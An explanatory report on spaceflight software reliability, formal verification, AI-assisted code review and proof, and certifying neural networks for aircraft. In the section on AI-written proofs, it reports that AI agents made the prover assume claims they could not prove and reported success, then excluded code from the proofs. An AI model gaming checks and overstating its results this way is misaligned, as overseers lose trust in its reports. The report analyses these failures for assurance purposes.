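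### Rough rates and how the choice of missions moves them

Launches provide the largest denominator for a failure rate. Between 1957 and 1999, 390 of 4,378 launches failed from all causes, or about 1 in 11. Prokop lists six launches from that period where software contributed to the loss of the rocket or left its payload in the wrong orbit: Mariner 1 in 1962, two Pegasus launches in 1994, Ariane 5 in 1996, Delta III in 1998 and Titan IV in 1999. Adding the Zenit makes seven, which is about 1 in 625 launches and just under 2% of the failures.

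This is closer to a minimum than a best estimate, because it leaves out any failure caused by software that investigators never traced to it. Six of the seven happened in the 1990s. If launches were spread evenly over the 43 years, about 1,020 took place in that decade, and its rate was about 1 in 170.

The seven spacecraft in Lutz and Mikulski's study give a far higher rate. NASA lost two of them. Software caused the loss of Mars Climate Orbiter and probably caused the loss of Mars Polar Lander. A third, Mars Global Surveyor, failed after a wrong command in 2006, ten years after its launch. The ranges below allow for chance but not for missing cases.

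| Missions counted | Losses involving software | Rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All launches, 1957–1999 | At least 7 of 4,378 | 0.16% | 0.06–0.33% |
| Launches in the 1990s | At least 6 of about 1,020 | 0.6% | 0.2–1.3% |
| Seven JPL spacecraft launched 1989–1999 | 2 of 7 | 29% | 4–71% |
| The same seven, including the 2006 loss | 3 of 7 | 43% | 10–82% |
| The seven and the two Mars rovers of 2003, without the 2006 loss | 2 of 9 | 22% | 3–60% |

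The estimates differ by a factor of more than 200, and the Shuttle, with no software-caused loss in 135 flights, would add an estimate of zero. Some of the difference is real, because a launch lasts minutes, while a planetary mission lasts years and may include a landing that nobody can rehearse in full. But the 29% estimate comes from only seven spacecraft, including two closely related missions that failed within three months of each other. It would be misleading to quote 29% as the normal risk from spacecraft software, or 0.16% as the risk for a new and complicated mission.

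NASA has records that could support better estimates. *Toward Baselining Software Anomalies in NASA Missions* (Layman, Zelkowitz and colleagues, 2012) analysed 14,500 anomalies on uncrewed missions and separated those involving software from the rest. *The nature of the times to flight software failure during space missions* (Alonso, Grottke and colleagues, 2012) studied how long software ran before it failed. But most anomalies do not destroy a spacecraft, so estimating the risk of loss would also require data on how each one ended.

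### Boeing Starliner's first flight

Starliner is a capsule that Boeing developed to carry NASA's astronauts to the International Space Station. It first flew in December 2019, without a crew. After separating from its Atlas V rocket, it was supposed to perform manoeuvres at set times on its mission clock.

Starliner set this clock by reading the time from the rocket. According to NASA, the rocket sets the correct time during the terminal count, the last part of the countdown, but a coding error made Starliner read it before the terminal count began. After separation, the capsule therefore behaved as though it were at a different point in the mission and did not perform the right manoeuvres. NASASpaceflight (2026) reports that the error prevented the guidance software from calculating the burn needed to reach its planned orbit. Starliner did not reach the station, and Prokop reports that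 the programme was delayed by several years.

Because the clock had failed, Boeing and NASA checked the software for other phases of the flight while the capsule was still in space, looking for errors that could threaten the mission. They found one in the software for disposing of the service module, which separates from the crew's capsule before landing, and corrected it in time. If the clock had worked, Starliner might have begun its return with that error uncorrected.

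Boeing had shortened its tests instead of simulating the mission in one run from launch to docking. Unlike most of the Shuttle's potentially fatal errors, the clock error did not require a broken part or a rare combination of events. A simulation that modelled the rocket's clock correctly and continued past separation could therefore have exposed it.

The flight shows two problems with counting incidents. Prokop's list has one entry for it, although the software contained at least two serious errors. Her teams also decided that the clock error was not a conventional programming error, but NASA blamed it on "an error in the coding".

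NASA planned for Starliner's first flight with astronauts, in 2024, to last eight to 14 days, but problems with the propulsion system extended it to 93. The capsule returned empty, and its two astronauts came home on a SpaceX spacecraft in March 2025. This setback does not belong in a count of software failures, but it shows that correcting a vehicle's software provides little evidence that the rest of the vehicle is safe.

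### Lunar landers and other recent losses

Prokop's list includes two spacecraft lost in 2023. Hakuto-R, a lunar lander built by ispace, crashed after its software treated its altitude data as invalid during the descent. Orbiter SN3, a space tug built by the company Launcher, went into an uncontrolled spin and lost power. The teams judged that extra code could have prevented both losses and that neither was an unknown-unknown. A third spacecraft, Voyager 2, temporarily lost contact with Earth that year because of a bad command.

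Hakuto-R was the third lunar lander on the list to fail in five years. In 2019, the Israeli lander Beresheet crashed after computer restarts shut down its engine, and India's Chandrayaan-2 lander crashed after its velocity deviated from the software's expected values. Like Mars Polar Lander, all three failed during descent, when controllers had little or no time to step in.

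## Remote Agent: formal checking of an autonomous controller

In May 1999 NASA gave a program called Remote Agent control of a whole spacecraft, Deep Space 1, for a trial planned to last two days. NASA had launched the probe in October 1998 to test new technology. Controllers normally send a spacecraft detailed commands, but they gave Remote Agent goals, and it worked out the commands on board.

*Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes the Remote Agent's three parts. A planner turned goals into a schedule of tasks, and the Executive ran them, many at the same time. Livingstone monitored the spacecraft, diagnosed failures and suggested remedies. People wrote the Remote Agent's rules and models, so it was not a learned system, although NASA called it artificial intelligence.

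### Why autonomy multiplies the paths to check

When a spacecraft follows a fixed list of commands, testers can run that list and some variations on it. An autonomous controller chooses its actions in response to events, so there are far more possible sequences. In *Software Construction and Analysis Tools for Future Space Missions*, Lowry expected autonomous rovers' software to have "orders of magnitude" more possible execution paths than the software of the time.

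Running several tasks at once adds to the problem, because the processor switches between them at moments the programmer does not control. Two tasks of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 orders, and three such tasks in about 5.6 trillion. Most orders give the same result, but an error may appear in only a few, and repeating a test may never produce any of those.

Remote Agent's testers started from the planned scenarios and varied them. They found 100–200 bugs in 18 months, mostly on simple simulators. The most realistic test equipment was overbooked and ran no faster than real time, so they used it only for planned scenarios and some timing tests. Because Remote Agent was an experiment, it did not have to meet the testing standards for flight software. Operators could switch it off with a single command if it misbehaved.

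Lowry also modelled how the number of mission-critical errors grows with the size of a program. Larger programs have more interactions between their parts, so in the model errors grow in proportion to size raised to the power of 1.2. Lowry assumed 0.4 expected errors at 100,000 lines, which gives 6.3 at a million. Nobody had validated the model. Its starting value may be too pessimistic, because Lowry based it on recent missions that included the two Mars spacecraft lost in 1999.

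### How model checking works

Model checking searches every state that a simplified version of a program can reach. A state records how far each task has got and the value of every variable. Engineers write the simplified version, called the model, and a property it should have, such as "the tasks never all wait for one another". The tool starts from the initial state, tries every next step, and continues from each new state it reaches. If a state violates the property, the tool prints the steps that led there. If the search finishes without a violation, the property holds for the model.

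Suppose tasks A and B take turns by sending each other signals. Before going to sleep, A checks a counter to see whether B has signalled since the last check. If so, A carries on working. If not, A sleeps until B's next signal. The following order of events stops both tasks:

1. A checks the counter and finds no new signal.
2. Before A falls asleep, the processor switches to B, which sends its signal. A is not asleep yet, so the signal wakes nobody.
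3. B goes to sleep until A signals.
4. A resumes where it left off and goes to sleep without checking again.

The two tasks are now deadlocked, each waiting forever for the other. A would have seen the change in the counter if B had signalled slightly earlier, and the signal would have woken A if it had come slightly later. A test reveals the error only if the switch between tasks happens to fall between A's check and its sleep, whereas a model checker tries a switch at every point. The fix is to put the check and the sleep in a "critical section", which other tasks cannot interrupt.

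### The errors found before flight

In April and May 1997, a group at NASA's Ames Research Center applied the SPIN model checker to the part of the Executive that managed a table of locks. The locks kept tasks from making conflicting demands, such as turning a camera on and off at once. The group reduced about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model with a limited number of tasks. Building the model took about 12 person-weeks, and checking it about one more week. A typical search covered 3,000 to 200,000 states and took 20 seconds or less.

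The group checked two properties. A task had to release all its locks before it ended, and it had to end if a condition it relied on stopped being true. The group found five errors. One broke the rule about locks, three broke the rule about ending tasks, and the fifth made some code run twice, which was inefficient but harmless. One of the serious errors was a gap between checking and sleeping, like the one in the example. The programmers said testing would probably have missed the errors.

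All five errors were also in the real code, but the code may have contained others that were missing from the model. The search was exhaustive only for the model, which the group had made by simplifying the program by hand, without proving that the simplification preserved every error.

### The deadlock in flight

Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on the morning of 17 May 1999. By the next morning it had achieved 70% of its objectives, but then the team noticed that it had not carried out a command. The Executive was stuck, although the rest of the spacecraft was healthy. Two tasks were each waiting for the other, because a signal had arrived after one of them checked for it but before that task went to sleep. This deadlock had never occurred in more than 300 hours of testing on JPL's flight testbed.

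The team found the cause that afternoon and completed the remaining objectives in a six-hour run on the Friday. They also wrote a fix, but mission managers decided not to send it because nobody had tested it enough and the deadlock was very unlikely to recur.

The Ames group had not checked the faulty code, which programmers wrote after the group's 1997 check ended. The code contained essentially the same error as one the group had already found, so the method could detect this kind of error. The group had set out to evaluate model checking, not to approve Remote Agent, and did not have the resources to check everything.

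After the Shuttle's 1981 simulator lock-up, IBM wrote seven questions based on a recurring pattern of errors and checked the whole program against them. If someone had reviewed all new Executive code for places where a signal could arrive between a check and a sleep, they might have found the deadlock with less work and without any model.

After the failure, the Remote Agent team challenged the Ames group to find the error in the source code without being told where it was. Some members read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. Others modelled those lines in Java, and by Sunday a tool called Java PathFinder had found the deadlock. But the group already knew that the failure involved communication between the planner and the Executive, and several members recognised the pattern from 1997. They were therefore using the tool to confirm a good guess, which is easier than searching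 a whole program with no leads.

Honeywell set the group a similar challenge with an aircraft operating system called DEOS. Testing had missed an error in how the system shared out processor time. The group found it by model checking, again without knowing the details beforehand. Honeywell had worried that even complete test coverage by the aviation regulator's standard would not reveal such errors. NASA now requires the same kind of coverage for safety-critical code.

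Better tools also sped up the work. Lowry reports that one person could analyse 30 lines a day in 1997 and 1,000 in 2002. The Shuttle's 420,000 lines would have taken 14,000 person-days at the 1997 rate and 420 at the 2002 rate. The time saved on such a large program would probably have been smaller, because the number of states can grow much faster than the number of lines.

### Where errors remain in proved software

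A formal proof can cover the code itself, for every possible input. Someone writes a mathematical specification and a proof that the code meets it, and a program called a proof checker confirms each step. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 errors found in three research systems with such proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In each system, several computers keep copies of the same data and follow a protocol, a set of rules for keeping the copies consistent.

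| Where the error was | Errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The proved protocols | 0 | None found in more than eight months |
| Code linking the proved part to the network, disk and users | 11 | A server deleted its old backup before it had safely written the new one |
| The specification or a test of it | 2 | A check in a test program could never fail |
| The verification tools | 3 | A tool reported success when the prover had crashed |

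The other specification error was an omission in IronFleet. Its code made sure that a server carried out each request only once, even if the network delivered it twice, but the specification did not require this. The researchers disabled the protection by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed every proof. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider it an error.

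The count of zero errors in the proved protocols also needs a qualification. In Verdi, a function generated from proved code could run out of memory and crash the server if another server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. Fonseca and colleagues attribute this to the surrounding software because the proof did not cover memory use, so the count excludes it.

For comparison, the researchers sampled a year of error reports from four widely used systems without proofs. Of 555 errors, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in every system. These systems were larger and had many more users to find errors, so the comparison does not measure the benefit of proof, but it suggests that proof helps with a part of the software that programmers often get wrong. An error can survive in proved code only if a programmer makes a mistake and the specification or tools have a matching flaw that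 hides it.

Errors were much denser in the unproved code at the systems' edges, which Fonseca and colleagues say typically had only a few hundred lines. If this code came to about 1,000 lines across the three systems, it had about 16 errors per thousand lines, well above Dvorak's figure of one for a good team. The systems were research prototypes, so flight software should do better, but a low average density can still hide a cluster of errors where proved code meets the rest of the system.

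### AI review of spaceflight code

AI tools now find errors in code that people have reviewed for years. In September 2025 a tool from the company AISLE found a security flaw in CryptoLib, NASA's software for protecting communications between spacecraft and the ground. Fort reports in AISLE's own account, *Command Injection in NASA CryptoLib (CVE-2025-59534)*, that the flaw had been in the login code for three years. Reviews and tests had missed it, partly because the dangerous steps were spread across several files. The maintainers released a fix within days.

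The news report *NASA spacecraft were vulnerable to hacking for 3 years and nobody knew* repeated the researchers' warning that hackers could have taken over missions, including Mars rovers, but an attacker would first have needed local access and control over the login settings. Vulners' *CVE-2026-22023* describes another flaw that remained in the library after the correction and was fixed in a later version.

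The Apollo guidance software is a harder test because thousands of people have read it. *A bug on the dark side of the Moon* (Garner, 2026) describes using Anthropic's AI model Claude to condense 130,000 lines of it into 12,500 lines of specification. The specification included a lock on the gyroscopes, and Claude traced every path that acquired it. One path, which the program took if the crew clamped the gyroscopes during an adjustment, never released the lock.

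The error was real, but testers had discovered it before Apollo 14 and programmers had fixed it before Apollo 15. Mike Stewart, who led the restoration of an Apollo computer, pointed this out in the online discussion *We found an undocumented bug in the Apollo 11 guidance computer code* (henrygarner, 2026). He added that changing programs would release the lock, so Garner's story of an astronaut stranded behind the Moon could not have happened. Garner corrected the article.

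Another reader found that the script meant to demonstrate the deadlock only printed the expected result, and rewrote it to run on an emulator. An AI reviewer can therefore be right about an error and still produce worthless evidence for it, so someone has to run the demonstration independently.

Outside spaceflight, TechRadar's *This might be one job where AI stepping up isn't such a* reports that AISLE's tools also found old flaws in OpenSSL, a library that secures much of the internet's traffic. A January 2026 release fixed 12 flaws that remained despite decades of review.

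AI has also greatly reduced the expert work needed for model checking. In *Specula*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026) built a system in which AI agents write the model and the properties, run the checker and reproduce each violation in the real program. Earlier models had taken the researchers months of expert work. Specula checked 48 programs and found 249 errors. The researchers reported 89 to developers, who had confirmed 68 by the time of the paper. Routinely checking the subsystem that failed on Deep Space 1 would now be reasonable, although flight code written in an unusual language might need extra work.

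### Proofs written by AI

People used to write most software proofs by hand, and the effort required kept them rare. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) shows that a general coding agent can write complete proofs without special tools. Lean (2026), the organisation behind the programming language and proof checker of the same name, reports that an AI converted the compression library zlib to Lean and proved it correct. One theorem is that compressing and then decompressing any data returns the original.

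That theorem alone would also hold for a program that copied its input unchanged and compressed nothing. The proofs therefore covered the compression method as well, and the program passed zlib's test suite. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that an AI agent ran 105 million tests on the program and found no memory errors in the proved code. It did find a memory error in Lean's runtime, which all Lean programs rely on, and a way to crash the unproved code that reads archive files. Both errors lay outside the proofs, as in the study by Fonseca and colleagues.

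Proof checkers have errors too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, which exploited a flaw in Lean's checker. The flaw could make the checker accept a proof of any statement, according to the release notes (Lean, 2026). *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (posted by skybrian) reports that the developers produced a fix an hour after receiving the report. A separately written checker did not have this flaw, though it had another. Using two checkers therefore helps, for the same reason Ord and colleagues recommend a second argument with different assumptions.

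*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) gives the most detailed account of AI-written proofs for security software. AI agents wrote almost all of a 77,700-line collection of encryption and communication programs, and an automatic prover confirmed 49,280 claims about the code. Philipp estimates that supervising the agents took 20 to 40 times less effort than comparable work by hand. The estimate is based on one program, which took a junior developer about six weeks and the agents' supervisor about six hours.

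Errors remained despite the proofs. In one encryption program, a routine was correct for the smallest setting but wrong for the larger ones. In another program, the agent swapped two items in the formula for a secret key. The proofs for both showed only that the code would not fail while running, for instance because a number grew too large, and no specification described the correct output. Official test data exposed the first error, and an attempt to communicate with OpenSSH, an independent program, exposed the second.

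The agents also worked around the checks. When one could not prove some claims, it told the prover to assume them and reported success. After Philipp banned this, agents excluded code from the proof in many places. A human reviewer caught the false assumptions, so the number of completed proofs is weak evidence unless someone also checks what the proofs assume and what code they exclude.

### Which defects cheaper proof would leave

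If proof and review take less work, a program of a given size should have fewer residual defects, because these methods find errors that people missed and engineers can check more of the code. None of these studies measures how large the reduction would be. If AI also lets a project write far more code, the total number of defects could rise even as the number per line falls.

Lutz and Mikulski's study of flight records gives a rough idea of the limit. Of the 44 flight-software changes they examined, 24 corrected only the code or the design. Preventing all 24 through perfect proof would have removed a little over half of the changes. The 11 changes that added a new requirement would have remained, because nobody had written those requirements for a proof to check.

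AI could help write the missing requirements, but recent results are discouraging. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), AI agents repaired real software, and some also had to write a specification and prove that their repair met it. The best version of this approach succeeded on 85.6% of tasks, compared with 85.0% for agents that skipped this step, and two other versions scored slightly below 85.0%. Agents did much better when the researchers gave them a correct specification. If an agent misunderstands the task, it can write the same misunderstanding into both the code and the specification, and the proof will then succeed.

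Specifications drawn from existing code have a related weakness. Specula's agents found that the database MongoDB can report data as saved before it is safely on disk, which breaks a standard rule. They also found evidence that the developers had chosen this for speed, so they wrote a weaker rule to match. That was reasonable here, but if the behavior had been a mistake, the same procedure could have made it a requirement.

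Agents can also satisfy a specification in ways its writers did not intend. In *Vero* (2026), an agent proved all 250 specifications in a group of five projects when it could write its own code, but only 201 when it had to use the existing code. The strongest agents replaced difficult algorithms with ones that were easier to prove correct. This can be good engineering, but a simpler algorithm may be too slow for a flight computer, and a proof does not rule that out unless the specification sets a time limit.

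Ariane 5 could still have failed if its software had been verified with a modern prover. The prover would have rejected the unprotected conversion unless the engineers had entered the assumption that the horizontal bias would stay below 32,768. Their experience with Ariane 4 suggested that it would, and with that assumption the prover would have accepted the code. Philipp could catch such mistakes with official test data and an independent program that already worked. A new spacecraft often has neither, so its engineers have to test their assumptions against a realistic simulation of the flight.

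## Neural networks in aircraft and the backups around them

People wrote Remote Agent's rules, so engineers could compare its code with what they had intended. They can't make this comparison for a neural network, because its numbers, called weights, are learned in training. The network uses these weights in layers of simple calculations, called neurons. Aircraft makers want to use networks for jobs such as finding a runway in a camera image, and regulators are still working out what evidence to ask for.

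### How aviation rules connect requirements to code

American and European regulators accept the DO-178C standard for checking software on aircraft. It has five levels, assigned by the worst effect a failure could have. Level A covers functions whose failure could be catastrophic. The checks become lighter down to level E, where a failure has no effect on safety.

The developer breaks a system's requirements down into high-level software requirements, then into low-level requirements that a programmer can turn directly into code. Suppose the software must warn the crew if the landing gear is still up below 300 metres. The low-level requirements specify the altitude reading, the gear switch and the comparison to make. The programmer writes those lines, and testers try altitudes just above and just below 300 metres. This gives reviewers a two-way trace between requirements, code and tests,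 like the one NASA requires.

Testers also measure how much of the code these tests ran. If no test reached a line, then a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the line should not be there. Measuring coverage is therefore a way to look for unintended behaviour.

### Why a runway detector breaks the chain

Nobody can write a complete rule for detecting a runway. Runways differ in width, surface and markings, and they look different at dusk, in rain or under snow. Some roads also look like runways. Developers instead collect thousands of images, label the runway in each, and train a network until its answers match the labels closely enough, so the dataset partly replaces a written specification.

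Rueß and Burton (2022) point out in *Safe AI* that current certification rules require a correct and complete specification before a system operates. They argue that systems in an open environment cannot have one, because some conditions are unknown in advance. Omissions are also harder to notice in a dataset than in written requirements. A reviewer may spot that a written requirement does not mention snow, but has to search the images to learn that none shows it.

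The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, identifies where requirements can no longer be traced. The designer cannot derive low-level requirements for the network from the high-level ones, because the trained network takes the place of the low-level requirements. Engineers can still use ordinary methods to check that the aircraft's computer multiplies and adds the weights correctly, but this does not show that the network will find a runway.

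Test coverage also stops being useful. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test image can give 100% coverage.

Developers can measure the network's errors on images they kept out of training, but those images usually come from the same collection as the training images and share its gaps. A good score is then evidence that the network matches the dataset, which is a form of verification. Validation means showing that the dataset matches the runways and weather that aircraft will meet. The Ariane 5 engineers had the same problem when they relied on experience from Ariane 4's trajectory.

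### A measured example

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) examines a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway's centreline after touchdown. The FAA sponsored the study, but it is not FAA policy. The system's neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between the two. Its data came from a flight simulator, with separate sets of images for four conditions. The table gives the average squared error across both estimates, so its values are useful only for comparison with each other.

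| Training images | Tested in the morning | Tested in the afternoon | Tested under overcast skies | Tested at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning only | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Night only | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four conditions | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

A developer who tested the morning network only in daylight would have had little warning of its error at night. Training on all four conditions helped a great deal, but the error at night was still four to six times as large as in the other conditions. About a quarter of the training images showed night scenes, so a shortage of them does not obviously explain the difference.

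All 179,327 training images showed the same simulated runway, so we cannot tell from them how well the network would work at another airport. Networks can work on new runways. AVweb (2022) reported, from a company announcement, that in flight tests Daedalean's landing system had recognised runways that were not in its training data. But a regulator would need to know how many new runways the tests covered and how they differed.

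### What regulators had agreed by late 2026

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began with general guidance centred on "learning assurance", meaning planned checks that the developer has found and corrected errors in the data and training. Developers must show that their data are correct and representative, test the network on independent data, and estimate how much worse it could do on new inputs. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA would at first accept only networks that finish learning from labelled examples before they enter service, and none at level A or B.

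In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply them to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026 EASA (2026) released a draft of its last planned guidance paper, which extends its guidance to systems that learn by trial and error and to operations with no human present. Comments on the draft closed in August.

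The FAA has worked from individual projects. In one, Collins Aerospace used a small network to recommend cruising altitudes to pilots, and the FAA approved a method for showing that the network met the rules. The software was level D because the pilot makes the decision. The network replaced a slower conventional algorithm, which gave engineers correct answers to compare it with, but a runway detector has no such algorithm to copy.

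The 2024 roadmap suggested that agreed methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), an FAA report on research that ended in September 2024, concluded that safety-critical uses still needed significant advances in assurance and certification.

The standards bodies SAE International, in the United States, and EUROCAE, in Europe, are writing a joint standard, called ARP6983 or ED-324, that adds a separate cycle for data, training and testing before the usual software process. In August 2025, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. In late October 2026, the web page of EUROCAE's working group, *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December.

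The first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the committee had not agreed on guidance for A and B. The FAA was also concerned that the draft had too much about the development process and too little about testing the finished network. The Mars Polar Lander supports this concern, because its team had completed a long list of process checks and still missed two serious errors.

Paul and colleagues try a different structure for the most critical level. Their safety argument has to establish three properties:

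- **Intent:** the written description captures what people need.
- **Correctness:** the system does what the description requires.
- **Innocuity:** anything else the system does is acceptably safe.

Intent roughly corresponds to validation, and correctness to verification. The FAA's roadmap calls innocuity the largest challenge for AI. In ordinary software, reviewers can at least single out lines of code that trace to no requirement, but they have no similar way to tell which of a network's weights to examine.

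### Proving chosen properties of a network

Engineers can prove some facts about a network without a full specification. The best-known case is a set of experimental networks for ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Its designers had calculated the best advice for many situations and stored it in a table of about two gigabytes. Researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce this table in about three megabytes. Each network took five numbers, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and scored five options, from no action to a strong turn left or right.

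Each network had 300 neurons in its inner layers. Each of these neurons adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. If we know which neurons output zero, the network reduces to a linear formula that a solver can check exactly. But 300 neurons allow 2^300 combinations, far too many to check one at a time. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues described a solver that rules out large groups of combinations at once and checks them separately only when necessary.

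The researchers checked ten properties on some or all of the networks. They proved that one network always advised a strong right turn when another aircraft was close and approaching from the left. For another network, the solver found a case that broke a property about when to stop or continue a gentle turn. Random tests could easily have missed this case. Like proofs of conventional software, these proofs covered only the chosen properties.

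ACAS Xu suited this method unusually well because its inputs were physical quantities, so researchers could define "close and approaching from the left" as ranges of numbers. A runway detector's inputs are pixels, and nobody can define all the images that contain a runway as ranges of brightness. Engineers can instead prove that small changes to a given image won't move the estimated position by more than, say, half a metre. Such a proof helps with camera noise but does not cover a new airport or a snow-covered runway.

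Size is another limit. Paul and colleagues used images from earlier researchers, who wanted to check their network with a proof tool called Marabou and so cropped each picture, converted it to grey and shrank it to 8 by 16 pixels. This left the network with 128 input numbers, whereas a realistic camera network can take more than 200,000. Newer tools can handle much larger networks than the 2017 solver, but mainly for small changes around one image at a time. Shrinking the picture makes the proof easier, but it may also remove details that matter for safety, such as a vehicle on the runway.

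A proof also depends on how the tool models the computer's arithmetic. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2020 that a tool that ignored rounding errors could certify a network as safe for all images close to a given one, even though the network misclassified one of them. Ariane 5 failed for a related reason, because its computer tried to store a number that was too large for the format it used.

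### Estimating confidence while the aircraft moves

If nobody can prove that a network is right about every image, a second program can estimate how likely the aircraft is to be in a safe position. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) describes this approach for an unmanned aircraft taxiing along a runway. A network of about 100 layers estimated the aircraft's position and heading from a camera on the wing, and a conventional controller steered. The assurance claim was that the aircraft would stay within 2 metres of the centreline.

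An earlier paper, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2019), in *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, measures uncertainty in the network's position estimates. That is not enough for a claim about the whole aircraft, which can drift off the line even when the network is accurate. The system-level method therefore works as follows:

1. The program divides the width of the runway into nine strips.
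2. A set of 280 decision trees, trained on simulated images, gives each strip a probability of containing the aircraft.
3. The program combines this with the network's estimates, the aircraft's previous position and a check for images unlike the training data.
4. It adds up the probabilities of the seven strips within 2 metres of the centreline.
5. It repeats the calculation for six moments over the next two seconds.

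In one test the program was about 95% confident that the aircraft was within the limit. That figure applies to one moment, and an aircraft more than 2 metres from the centreline may still be well inside the runway, so it can't be compared directly with the usual target for catastrophic failures on large airliners, about 1 in a billion per flight hour. It is still clearly a much weaker kind of claim. The 95% also holds only if the program's own model is sound, which is the problem that Ord and colleagues' formula addresses.

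The program rejected the safety claim when it estimated at least a 30% chance that the aircraft was outside the limit. Engineers chose this threshold to balance the danger of leaving the runway against the drawbacks of stopping too often. The table shows the program's results in simulated conditions not used in development. A violation means the aircraft was actually outside the limit.

| Network's training images | Test conditions | Violations the original system recognised | Violations the added program recognised | False alarms from the added program |
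|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afternoons, clear and overcast | Clear, 7:30 am | 95% | 100% | 0% |
| Afternoons, clear and overcast | Clear, 10:15 am | 87% | 100% | 0% |
| Afternoons, clear and overcast | Overcast, 7:30 am | 85% | 100% | 0% |
| Clear mornings and afternoons | Overcast, 12:15 pm | 1% | 99% | 20% |
| Clear mornings and afternoons | Clear, 11:45 am | 20% | 80% | 2% |

The original system missed almost every violation under the overcast sky at 12:15. It also missed 80% on a clear morning, although it had been trained on clear mornings. The added program did far better, but it raised a false alarm in a fifth of the safe cases under that overcast sky.

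These results came from a simulator and covered only a few conditions. The added program may also have had an advantage, because its training images seem to have come from the conditions used for both versions of the network. If so, they included overcast afternoons, which the second version was not trained on. The program is also partly a learned system, so it needs its own assurance.

### Run-time assurance and what its monitor must detect

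Run-time assurance lets an unverified controller operate an aircraft while a simpler, checked controller stands ready to take over. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001. A monitor predicts where each proposed action will lead. It allows the action if the backup could still bring the aircraft to safety afterwards, and otherwise gives control to the backup.

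The monitor has to switch to the backup before the aircraft reaches the limit of safe operation. Suppose an aircraft is drifting sideways at 2 metres per second, and the monitor and backup together need 3 seconds to stop the drift. The monitor must then switch while the aircraft is at least 6 metres from the edge of the runway. If it switches only when the wheels cross the edge, even an error-free backup cannot keep the aircraft on the runway.

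Under this arrangement, engineers have to prove only that the monitor switches in time and that the backup can recover, not that the network always steers well. The FAA's roadmap raises the question of why a backup that can guarantee safety isn't in charge all the time. One good reason is that the backup gets less done. For example, a backup that always brakes to a stop keeps a taxiing aircraft safe but would prevent it from reaching its gate.

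The monitor also needs an accurate position for the aircraft. If it gets the position from the same runway detector as the controller, one detector error can make the aircraft veer off and also prevent the monitor from detecting the deviation. A better monitor would use another source, such as satellite navigation or a radio beam along the runway. The network's own confidence is a poor substitute, because it can be high even when the network is wrong in conditions that were not in its training data.

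Some tasks have no simple backup. Paul and colleagues add a filter that blocks unusual images before they reach the network. This prevents some wrong outputs, but the network produces no output when an image is blocked, and they rate the loss of steering during landing as catastrophic too. Their design uses three cameras, each with its own network and filter. This helps if one camera breaks, but much less if darkness or an unfamiliar runway causes errors in all three networks.

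### How shared failures weaken a backup

For two layers of protection, the chance that both miss a danger is:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first has missed)

Suppose two layers each miss 1% of dangerous cases. If their failures are independent, both miss 1% × 1%, or 0.01%. But if the second layer misses 10% of the cases that get past the first, both miss 1% × 10%, or 0.1%. This is ten times the risk, although each layer still misses only 1% when tested alone.

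Testing each layer separately therefore can't confirm the lower figure. By the rule of three, 300 dangerous cases without a miss would support an upper limit of 1% on one layer's miss rate. Directly supporting a 0.01% limit for the pair would take about 30,000 dangerous cases with both layers running and none missed by both.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification. The program used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million more cases and compared the answers with those of a carefully tested reference program.

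The versions were individually reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were correct in more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more versions failed together in 1,255 cases, whereas independent failures would have produced about 126. In two cases, eight versions failed at once.

Some students had made the same mistake in a difficult part of the problem. Others had made different mistakes that happened to cause failures on the same unusual inputs. Keeping programmers apart does not prevent these shared failures, because they still have to solve the same hard cases.

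Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained the effect mathematically a year earlier. Let q be the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on a given input, which is higher for hard inputs. Across all inputs, the chance that two versions both fail is the average of q², which equals the square of the average plus the variance of q. If failures were independent, it would be only the square of the average. Suppose q is 10% for the hardest 1% of inputs and zero for the rest. Each version then fails on 0.1% of all inputs on average, and two versions fail together on 0.01%, a hundred times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

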